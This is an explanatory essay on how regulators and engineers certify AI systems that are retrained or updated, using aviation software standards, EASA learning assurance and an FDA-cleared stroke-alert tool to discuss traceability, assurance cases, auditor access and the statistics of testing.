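# Human approval in the certification of AI systems that keep improving

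## What does a human approve when a changing system is certified?

In certification, a person or body with the authority to do so examines a product and declares that it meets stated requirements. Regulators run similar procedures under names such as approval, clearance or authorisation. In engineering, examiners have traditionally relied on the design, meaning the requirements, drawings, architecture and, in recent decades, source code. This is harder with AI systems because training fixes much of their behaviour in a large set of numbers that nobody can usefully read, and because some systems keep changing after the examiner has certified them.

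*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks the procedure into steps. It begins with a claim about an object, for example that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard turns the claim into requirements that someone can check, and testing, inspection or an audit yields evidence. A reviewer examines the evidence, decides whether it demonstrates that the pot meets the requirements, and signs a statement (an attestation) recording the decision. Surveillance follows, to support the statement's continued validity. A set of NIST slides presents surveillance as the question "What about assurances next week?", which applies literally to a system that retrains every week.

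A standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord, but not its heating element, cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, however honestly the laboratory tests the cord.

Standards also differ in how much of the design they specify. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, while a design standard specifies copper of a given gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. A tester can apply a performance standard to an AI system even if nobody understands its inner workings, but that alone does not settle the AI case. Pipe testers put a sample under pressure, not the pipe that goes into the wall, and the result applies to the installed pipe only because the factory makes every pipe the same way.

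### The design and the copies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a model of aircraft under Part 21 of the federal regulations. The applicant submits a "type design" with test reports and computations, and certifies that it has complied with the requirements. The FAA examines the type design, completes its tests and inspections, and makes its own finding on compliance. A type design consists mostly of documents: drawings and specifications that define the configuration, and information on dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes. *Design representation* is the general term for documents and models that describe how a system is built, which for software include architecture diagrams and source code.

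The certificate covers that description and its operating limitations. Further checks are needed to establish that each aircraft matches the description. A manufacturer with a production certificate must run a quality system that ensures every product conforms to the approved design, and must flight-test each aircraft it builds, except those it exports unassembled. A manufacturer that builds under the type certificate alone must also provide a statement that the product conforms to the certificate and is in a condition for safe operation. Conformity in this narrow sense means that a shipped copy matches an approved design.

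Certification rests on the assumption that the thing reviewed is the thing used, and several aviation rules protect that assumption. Once the applicant has shown that a test aircraft matches its drawings, nobody may alter that aircraft before the FAA's test unless the FAA agrees. After certification, a change counts as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Nearly every other change is major and needs an amended or supplemental certificate. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation, the applicant must apply for a new type certificate.

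Certification can handle changes to an aircraft because somebody proposes each change, draws it, and can say beforehand which characteristics it will affect. That prediction isn't possible when a neural network is retrained, because every weight may shift a little and no engineer can tell from those shifts which behaviours changed.

It is easier to check that two copies match in software than in aircraft, because copies of a file can be identical in a way that two wings never are, and a checksum confirms it in seconds. The difficulty is that the system may change after the review, so the file running on Tuesday may not be the one the reviewer saw in March.

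### A tool that alerts doctors to strokes

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that checks brain scans and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a stroke. This example is based on a real tool, ContaCT, from the company Viz.AI. ContaCT analyses CT angiograms, which are scans that show the blood vessels, and messages a specialist when it detects a suspected blockage in a large vessel of the brain. In February 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted Viz.AI's request for ContaCT under the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of low- to moderate-risk device with no equivalent already on the market.

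The illustrative tool starts with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, the figures that Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give for ContaCT. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a blockage that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of scans without a blockage that it leaves alone. In symbols:

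- sensitivity = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed blockages)
- specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alerts)

Given 1,000 scans of which 100 show a blockage, the tool catches 87 blockages and misses 13. It also raises false alerts on 99 of the other 900 scans, so a little less than half of its alerts are correct. If only 10 scans in 1,000 show a blockage, the tool raises about 109 false alerts and 9 true ones, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Feng and colleagues say these two measures are popular because they tend not to depend on how common the disease is.

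The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *DEN170073* reproduces, has slightly higher numbers. On 300 scans, half of them with a blockage, ContaCT reached a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5) and a specificity of 89.6% (83.7 to 93.9). According to the summary, the reviewers had these test results, a hazard analysis, a requirements specification, an architecture chart, and a design specification that traced each requirement to its implementation and its test. The software raised an alert by comparing a measurement of the vessels with a fixed threshold of 60 mm. Viz.AI ran the study on version 1.0, the version it submitted. As in aviation, the reviewers had documents and tests that matched a single version.

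### Four ways to change

Suppose now that the tool improves. What a reviewer can approve depends a good deal on how it does so.

The simplest case is a *locked system* with occasional new versions. The same scan gives the same answer until someone releases a new version. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on evaluating adaptive medical devices, describes this as the traditional arrangement for clinical AI. ContaCT seems to fit it, since Innolitics also holds a later FDA submission for the device, from October 2022, under its new name, Viz LVO. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* notes that locking does not guarantee steady performance. Performance can still shift when hospitals buy new scanners or their mix of patients changes.

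A developer may instead *retrain on a schedule*, such as every quarter, using the scans collected since the last round. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* calls such models adaptive. They learn in distinct steps, and each step produces a fixed version that can be tested. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls both locked and periodically retrained systems "learned AI" because both are static in operation. Every new version has to go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the developer can update the system.

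A *continuously learning system* alters its own parameters during use. If the stroke tool worked this way, the model that read a scan at noon could differ from the one that read a scan at nine, and no version would last long enough to be tested. The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of such a system. Safety assurance would have to address the learning itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic that may need new regulations. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) covers working examples, clinical trials whose algorithms update themselves while the trial runs. The trial protocol specifies the update rule beforehand and doesn't allow manual adjustments, so a reviewer can approve the rule but not the parameters it will produce. In a pilot study called MiWaves, the designers kept the learning stable by choosing a simple Bayesian method whose updates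 follow from an exact formula.

The remaining possibility is that *AI systems do the improving*, by writing the code for the next version or running the experiments that determine what goes into it. This can overlap with the other cases because it concerns who does the work, not when the system changes. For example, a coding agent could produce the entire annual release of a locked tool. The FAA already lists the generation of AI models among the uses of AI in design, and it holds companies responsible for their products however they produce them.

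Some researchers want deployed systems to update themselves. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) count a robot's update as self-evolution only if it draws on experience, lasts, and involves some mechanism by which the robot itself explores, reflects or reconfigures. Such updates can change the robot's skill library and planning workflow as well as its learned parameters. A reviewer who compared only the weights of two versions would miss changes to the skill library or workflow.

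Most AI systems in regulated use today are locked. In 2019, Feng and colleagues wrote that the FDA's device centre had approved only locked algorithms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that most AI devices under the FDA use fixed algorithms, and reports that no generative AI device has been authorised. Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid robots are also trained offline and then frozen. Scheduled retraining is probably rarer, though nobody seems to publish a count, and continuous learning in medicine seems to be a research practice for now. Developers use coding agents every day, though, and a product's version number doesn't show whether AI wrote any of its code.

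The rules may partly cause the shortage of adaptive systems. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty, in both the US and the EU, to approval procedures that regulators designed for systems that do not change. If this is right, the current number of adaptive systems is poor evidence of how many developers would like their systems to keep learning.

### Why nobody reads the code

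People often say that nobody can inspect an AI system's code. They may mean that humans can't interpret the learned parameters, that the owner refuses access, or that there is too much to read. These problems need very different remedies.

Illegibility is the deepest of these problems. Even if the stroke tool's developer handed over every weight, the reviewer would not understand the tool any better. Conventional assurance, as the FAA explains, assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The designer derives each low-level requirement from a higher one and can show the link. In a learned model, the lowest-level requirement is the trained network itself, and nobody can trace its thousands of weights to a higher requirement. The reviewer therefore needs different evidence, such as measurements of outputs and *learning assurance*, which means planned checks on the data, training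 and testing. Medicine offers a partial precedent, as Feng and colleagues point out that regulators judge drugs primarily on efficacy and safety, even where nobody completely understands the biological mechanism.

Law or contract can remedy an owner's refusal to give access, since the obstacle is not technical. Part 21 requires an applicant for a certificate to let the FAA make any inspection and any flight or ground test it needs to determine compliance. An owner with real trade secrets might prefer an independent laboratory bound by a duty of confidence.

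Volume is a labour problem. Even if every line of code is readable and the owner is willing to share it, a reviewer can't check a million lines in a fortnight. More reviewers, better tools or less code would help. So would triage. In aviation, each component gets one of five design assurance levels, based on whether its failure would be catastrophic, have no safety effect, or fall somewhere in between, and that level sets how much scrutiny it receives. Of the obstacles to review, AI-written updates will probably worsen this one most, because writing code has become easier much faster than checking it has.

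A company that doesn't want to open its repository can mix these up by arguing that neural networks are black boxes. But a stroke tool also contains ordinary code that loads the scan, checks its quality, applies the threshold and sends the message, and a competent engineer can read all of that.

### Who signs, and for what

NIST's *Learn the Basics* names four parties that may assess conformity: the supplier, the purchaser or user, an independent third party, and the government. For the stroke tool, these are the developer's release manager, the hospital that operates it, a certification body, and the FDA. StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* uses "certification" only for the third party's statement. The developer's own statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity.

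The people and organizations that sign differ in what they know about the system and what they gain from approving it. The release manager can see everything but wants to ship. The FDA's reviewer can refuse, but works largely from what the developer submits. The hospital knows its own scanners and patients but seldom sees inside the product. A certification body has no stake in the sale, although the NIST slides note that it has a financial interest in the assessment. Aviation combines a statement from the applicant with a separate finding by the FAA. It also keeps responsibility with the designer, and the FAA emphasizes that an AI system cannot be accountable for anything.

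What an approval means also depends on what is being approved. Approving a *system* means accepting one version for one use, as the FDA did with ContaCT 1.0. Approving an *update* means accepting version 1.1 in place of 1.0, perhaps on evidence that covers only what changed. Approving a *process of updating* means accepting versions that do not exist yet, provided they are produced in an agreed way. The FDA now does this by approving change plans in advance. Approving a *single output* means accepting one answer, as when a specialist opens the scan behind an alert and agrees that it shows a blockage.

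Aviation regulators have been approving processes for decades. The holder of a production certificate works under a quality manual that it must submit to the FAA for approval, and a new aircraft from its factory is entitled to an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may still inspect it. But a production line is meant to make the same aircraft again, while retraining is meant to produce a different, better model, and proof that the developer followed the procedure does not establish that the new model is better.

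Approving a system's outputs is different from approving the system, though the two are easily confused. A hospital can truthfully report that a doctor looks at every alert even if nobody outside the developer has looked at last month's update. A doctor who looks only at alerts also does not see the 13 in every 100 blockages that the tool missed. With ContaCT, radiologists could still find those because they continued to read every scan.

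## What can still be reviewed in the design?

Ordinary aviation software is reviewed very closely, so it shows clearly what a reviewer loses when training produces part of the design. The main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US standards body. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issues the equivalent ED-12C. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard.

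An aircraft may need a warning that sounds when it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers record this as a high-level requirement. They then design the software's structure and write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as "set the warning flag if radio altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down". A programmer turns that into an if-statement. Testers write cases from the requirements and run them on the finished program. At each step the developer keeps a *trace*, a record of which item came from which.

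A reviewer can follow the trace down from each requirement to check whether it has code and a test, and up from each line of code to check whether it has a reason to exist. If a line leads back to no requirement, the program may do something nobody asked for, and the developer has to justify the line or remove it.

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the middle of the five assurance levels, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false, and at level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The gear warning has two conditions, so three tests are enough for level A: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If no test had taken the aircraft below 500 feet, the coverage report would show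 that the line setting the flag never ran, and the reviewer would know which behaviour the tests had missed.

### Where the trace breaks

If we replace the gear warning with a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, each layer of the network computes something like h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets. The code for this takes a few lines, and a reviewer can trace them to a requirement to do the arithmetic correctly. But whether the network recognises a runway depends on the numbers in W and b, and no single number corresponds to "runway" or to any other requirement. In *Final Report AFE 87*, a joint study by aircraft makers, the FAA and NASA, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) identify this as the conflict with existing assurance, which requires explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code.

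Code coverage also fails as a measure of testing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage because one image passes through the whole network. The tester has then run all the code but learned only how the network handles that image.

Engineers also normally list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a learned model's abnormal behaviour.

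As with the stroke tool, reviewers can still check the ordinary code around the model, and someone still has to specify what the runway finder is for and how well it must work. The FAA therefore proposes separating the trained model, which it treats as a mathematical function that needs new methods, from its implementation, which it treats as "entirely traditional".

### Learning assurance step by step

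Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the left, code at the bottom and tests on the right. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, added a second V for data and training. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) describes the resulting W-shaped process, and EASA set detailed objectives for it in a March 2024 concept paper. The purpose is to show that the developer found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on data it has not seen.

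The developer first lists the operating conditions and gives each a range. For the runway finder, these include altitude, weather and time of day, as well as sensor properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. The model's range can be narrower than the aircraft's, for example if the aircraft may fly in fog but may not use the model in it. Experts then check whether the list is complete.

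The developer then sets requirements for the data: where the images may come from, how accurate they must be, who labels them and by what rules, and how to protect them from corruption. The developer must also be able to trace each image from its origin through every processing step. In a learned system, this record partly replaces the trace to source code.

Then the developer checks the data against those requirements. One method divides the operating conditions into cells and counts the images in each. An empty cell, such as dusk with light snow at low altitude, is a gap that a reviewer can see without understanding the network. But the method quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. Five parameters with ten bands each give 100,000 cells, and eight give 100 million. EASA also accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image, so judging whether the data is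 complete takes a lot of expert work.

The developer splits the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

Before training, the developer records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the error measure it will minimise and the initial settings. Afterwards the training curves go into the file, together with evidence that a repeat of the training gives a similar model. EASA also wants a quantified limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One classical limit that EASA quotes is

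G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where G is the gap, N is the number of training examples, d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Take d = 100,000, a million training images and δ = 0.05. The formula then guarantees only that the gap is below 0.55, so a model that errs on 2% of training images might err on more than half of the images in flight. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 would take about 12 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models such limits are often too loose to be useful, and lets applicants derive one from a large test set instead.

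The developer next verifies the trained model by measuring its performance on the test set and testing each requirement. They check whether the learning is stable by slightly changing the training data or the random starting point, and whether the finished model is stable by adding sensor noise. They also test the model on edge cases, inputs from outside the operating conditions, and inputs that an optimisation program has constructed to cause errors.

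The last step is to verify the deployed model, which can differ from the trained one. The model is trained on large computers but runs on a small one in the aircraft. Before deployment, engineers freeze the network, convert it to another format and perhaps store its weights with fewer digits. These changes can shift the results, as can a different mathematical library. The developer therefore repeats the tests on the converted model, accounts for any difference, and checks the code that runs it against the ordinary software standards.

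When the developer retrains the model, only part of this evidence carries over. The operating conditions and the data requirements can still apply if the use is the same. The data checks, training records and both rounds of verification concern one dataset and one set of weights, so the developer has to produce them again for the new version. EASA also warns that if developers see the test results and go back to change the data or the training, they may invalidate the test set and need a new one. A company that retrains the stroke tool every quarter and checks it against the same 300 scans runs into this problem each time.

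### What regulators accept so far

Both regulators have started with "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use. In its roadmap of July 2024, the FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for such models, though it will need new guidance on how to comply. Agreed international methods for the most critical learned systems might take three to five years. "Learning" AI, which adapts in operation, has lower priority, and the FAA thought its assurance would remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, an applicant must confirm that the system cannot learn online, and EASA will not "at this stage" accept one that can. The same rule would exclude a stroke tool that learned between nine o'clock and noon, but would still allow one that retrained every quarter.

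Collins Aerospace has taken a learned model through part of the US certification process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works there, the company built a small neural network to replace a slower conventional algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a mistake would matter little. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. This shows that a regulator can agree on terms for a learned component, but it is little evidence of whether the same could be done for a component that an aircraft depends on to stay in the air.

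The European texts are further along, though several are still drafts. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for individual branches of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in a paper for a September conference EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

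ARP6983/ED-324, a draft industry standard, is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt in use, and it covers nothing above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has given the end of 2026 as the target.

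### An assurance case for the stroke tool

Together, these steps produce thousands of pages, and a reviewer needs an argument for why they show that the system is safe. An *assurance case* is that argument. It breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions they depend on. A small one for the stroke tool might look like this.

- *Claim:* version 1.0 is acceptably safe as an extra prompt to specialists in hospitals where radiologists still read every scan.
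- *First sub-claim:* the model's vessel measurement, compared with the 60 mm threshold, separates scans with a blockage from scans without one well enough. *Evidence:* the study of 300 scans.
- *Second sub-claim:* the surrounding software applies the threshold correctly and messages the right specialist. *Evidence:* traced requirements, a code review and delivery tests.
- *Assumption:* a measurement of 60 mm means the same as it did when the developer chose the threshold.

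Suppose the developer retrains the model and it learns to follow faint vessels further, so that its measurements come out 5 mm longer on average and may well be closer to an expert's. The alert code is unchanged, so its trace is intact and its tests still pass. But the threshold now divides the scans differently, and the tool may miss more blockages or raise more false alerts. The update would look like an improvement to a reviewer who looked only at what had changed. With the assurance case, the reviewer would see that the update had broken the assumption, and would ask for a new test of the whole tool. NASA (2024) states in its slides on learned components that developers must check such assumptions during design and again in operation.

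The FAA is exploring a template for these arguments with three properties. Intent means that the specification captures what people want, correctness means that the system meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to assure for AI. In conventional software, much of this assurance comes from the upward trace, which exposes lines of code that serve no requirement. A neural network may have learned unwanted behavior from its training data, but reviewers can't find that behavior by looking for unneeded lines of code.

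### How far inside the reviewer may look

The evidence also depends on what the developer lets the reviewer touch. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs with auditors who can also examine the model's internals or the records of its development. For the stroke tool, the differences would be roughly these:

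| Access | What a reviewer can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run chosen scans and count the errors | Whether the developer trained on the same patients; failures on scans nobody thought to try |
| Training records and data | Find duplicate patients, missing scanner types and bad labels | What the model learned from the data |
| The model itself | Search for small changes to a scan that flip the result; examine internal signals; retrain a copy | A complete explanation of its behaviour |

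Casper and colleagues argue that output tests give auditors little help in understanding why a system fails and can produce misleading results. Nobody can read the weights, but reviewers with access to the model can still run calculations on it, such as working out which change to each pixel would raise the error fastest. This lets them find failures that random trials would probably miss. The developer can let reviewers run these calculations on its own computers without releasing the weights.

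Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets an order in which a certification body may ask for access. This paragraph describes the 2024 text, which the EU amended in 2026. The body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if need be. It may demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Last, it may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and found them insufficient. Trade secret law still applies. If the system fails the requirements on training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

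These powers cover only some high-risk systems. Under the 2024 text, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems, and the full Annex VII procedure is mainly for some biometric systems. Article 43 extends the powers over data, tests and models to products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices. This would include a stroke tool in a high enough risk class. Aircraft fall under the EASA rules instead.

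Putting the data first is sensible for a tool with one narrow task. A reviewer who finds the same patient in the training and test sets learns more, and sooner, than one who spends a month on the weights. Allowing access to the model's internals only as a last resort is harder to defend. Some faults can be found only by examining those internals, and if the external tests find no problems, the body has no obvious grounds for calling them insufficient. Casper and colleagues would give auditors this access much more readily. Their case is strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses no one can list in advance.

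### Diligence and safe behaviour

Most of the evidence in learning assurance concerns what the developer did, and diligent work doesn't guarantee a safe system. A developer could document every image, save every training curve, complete every planned test, and still ship a stroke tool that fails on patients with metal implants.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar concern about ARP6983/ED-324, which is that the draft emphasises the development process over the deployed product. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the model, including its precision, its expected error, the confidence in that error estimate and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports a further criticism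 that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024) lists useful activities but does not specify how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality.

The safety record of software developed under DO-178C is weaker support for certifying neural networks by process than it seems. DO-178C also prescribes activities, and completing them yields no probability that the software will fail, yet airliners have flown on such software for decades with a very good record. But a second engineer can read the code that the DO-178C process produces and find errors in it, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

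Test results mean little without knowing how the model was developed. A sensitivity of 87.8% on 300 scans is strong evidence if the model never saw those patients and the scans resemble the hospital's own. The same figure is nearly worthless as evidence if the developer trained the model on half of those scans. EASA makes a similar point when it says that the behaviour of a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The standards committee adds that its draft does set performance requirements at system level, so its dispute with the FAA is partly over emphasis.

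The objection is still right that a clean file cannot replace measuring the deployed model. But the file can justify refusing to approve a use. If it shows that the training and test scans include no patients with metal implants, the reviewer can exclude those patients from the approved use without knowing how the tool would read their scans.

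## What can outputs show?

Even when nobody can read a model, a reviewer can run it and count its errors. *Output evidence* means measurements of what a system does, on test cases or in use, that someone can gather without knowing how it works. Suppose the stroke tool catches 348 of 400 confirmed strokes, a sensitivity of 87%. That figure describes patients whose diagnoses are already known. The reviewer has to decide about next month's patients, and the figure applies to them only under certain conditions.

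### From the test set to next month's patients

The test cases have to resemble the cases the tool will be used on. Suppose the tool misses 10% of strokes on clear scans and 40% on blurry ones. If a tenth of the test set's strokes have blurry scans, the tool misses 13% overall, which gives the sensitivity of 87%. In a hospital where an old scanner blurs three scans in ten, the same tool misses 19%. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about software in general. A program's reliability is its reliability in a particular environment, and in 1993 nobody could reliably convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A hospital can do the conversion for the stroke tool if the developer reports clear and blurry scans separately, but it can't do so for differences that nobody recorded.

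Someone also has to know the right answer for each scan. Suppose 100 patients in a test set have a blockage and the tool catches 87. If the experts who labelled the scans overlooked 8 of the 13 faint blockages that the tool missed, the test set will contain only 92 labelled blockages, and the measured sensitivity will be 87 out of 92, or 95%, instead of 87%. The 8 shared mistakes will also be counted as correct negatives. More scans labelled by the same experts would not correct this error. The developer needs a better source of answers, such as a second test or the patient's later diagnosis.

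The test scans must also be new to the tool, and a developer breaks that condition by using them, instead of a separate validation set, to choose between models. If a developer tries 20 equally good models on the same 400 strokes and keeps the one that scores highest by luck, its score will be about 3 points too high on average, assuming the models' errors are unrelated.

A tool can also do well on average but work badly for one group of patients. If 40 of the 400 strokes come from one make of scanner, the sensitivity for that make is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. A reviewer who cares about a subgroup has to ask for enough cases in that subgroup, however large the whole test set is.

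What the developer tests also matters. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. They write about vehicles and drones, but the same is true of the stroke tool, whose alerts can get worse when its vessel measurement improves. The 400 scans should therefore go through the whole tool, from loading the image to sending the message. A developer also cannot make up for a narrow test set by showing that it activates most of the network's units. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tests that activated more units did not necessarily find more faults.

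### How many strokes are enough?

Even a perfectly representative test set is a sample, and another 400 patients would have given a slightly different result. For a measured sensitivity s on n strokes, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

With s = 0.87 and n = 400, the interval is 87% plus or minus 3.3 points, or roughly 84% to 90%. If many teams repeated the study and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a developer who wants an interval half as wide needs four times as many strokes.

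When a system is updated, the reviewer wants to know whether version 1.1 is at least as good as version 1.0. Finding no significant difference between them is not enough to show this, because a test with 50 strokes per version would usually find none even if the update had lowered sensitivity by 5 percentage points. In a *non-inferiority* test, the reviewer first chooses a margin, the largest loss that will still count as "no worse", and requires the developer to produce data that rule out a loss that large.

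When the two versions are in fact equally good and the developer tests them on separate groups of patients, the number of strokes needed per version is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2s(1 − s) / m²

where m is the margin. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing an update that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives an equally good update an 80% chance of passing, so one good update in five will still fail. With s = 0.87, a margin of 5 points takes about 560 strokes per version and a margin of 2 points about 3,500. If one scan in ten shows a blockage, the developer must collect about 35,000 ordinary scans per version to find 3,500 strokes, which is a lot to ask of a company that retrains every quarter.

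The choice of margin affects patients, because a margin of 5 percentage points allows an update that misses up to 50 more strokes in every 1,000. Small losses can also add up if the developer repeats the comparison over many updates. False alerts need a margin too, because a tool can maintain its sensitivity by alerting more often.

Testing both versions on the same scans usually takes far fewer scans than testing each on a separate set. Only strokes that one version catches and the other misses affect the difference between them, and both tend to miss the strokes that are hard to see. Suppose each version misses 13% of all strokes, and 10% of all strokes are missed by both. Then each version misses 3% that the other catches, so they disagree on 6%. In the formula, 0.06 replaces 2s(1 − s), which is about 0.23.

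| Margin | Separate patients | Same scans, 6% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 560 strokes per version | about 150 strokes in total |
| 2 points | 3,500 strokes per version | about 930 strokes in total |

The figure of 150 is rough because it relies on only about nine disagreements. The saving also shrinks if the new version makes very different mistakes from the old one, as it might after a change of architecture. Before the test, the developer can only estimate how often the versions will disagree, so a careful developer plans for more disagreement than expected.

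### When failures are rare

Missed strokes are common enough to count, but other failures, such as the tool freezing and sending no alerts, should almost never happen. A tester may run the tool thousands of times without seeing a freeze, and the reviewer then has to decide what that clean record proves.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

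(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same rule applies to small groups of patients. If the tool catches all 30 strokes among patients with metal implants, it may still miss about one in ten such strokes.

To show that the tool freezes less than once in 10,000 scans, a tester needs 30,000 scans without a freeze. If it freezes once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 scans in total. This is feasible for ordinary software on a fast computer, provided the scans are representative and are separate trials rather than near-copies of one scan.

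Aviation requires far greater reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give its most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of running a single copy. The requirement is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

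In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one in 10 billion per hour. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure probability.

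Extrapolating from a program's falling failure rate does not remove the need for very long testing. In this method, developers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and fit a curve to the failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the curve continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and each later bug causes failures less often and takes longer to find.

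Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but run quickly under test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. The stroke tool seems fast enough to qualify, since a computer can run it on thousands of scans overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct. Although a computer can detect a freeze by itself, detecting a missed stroke requires a confirmed diagnosis.

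Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which test results revise a belief that the observer already holds. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will survive another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer who strongly believes from the start that the program is reliable needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that belief.

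A good development method could in principle justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, its expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is encouraging for most purposes but far too low for a requirement of one in a billion. They also find that a good method combined with a long test without failures justifies only modestly more confidence than either alone.

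Software this reliable may still exist. Some products have shown very high reliability over many copies and years of use, but the argument is that nobody could have known beforehand that they would. Strigini (2025) recalls in workshop slides that Littlewood was asking in the 1980s how a one-in-a-billion requirement for electronic flight controls had become "a claimed fact" in Airbus sales talk.

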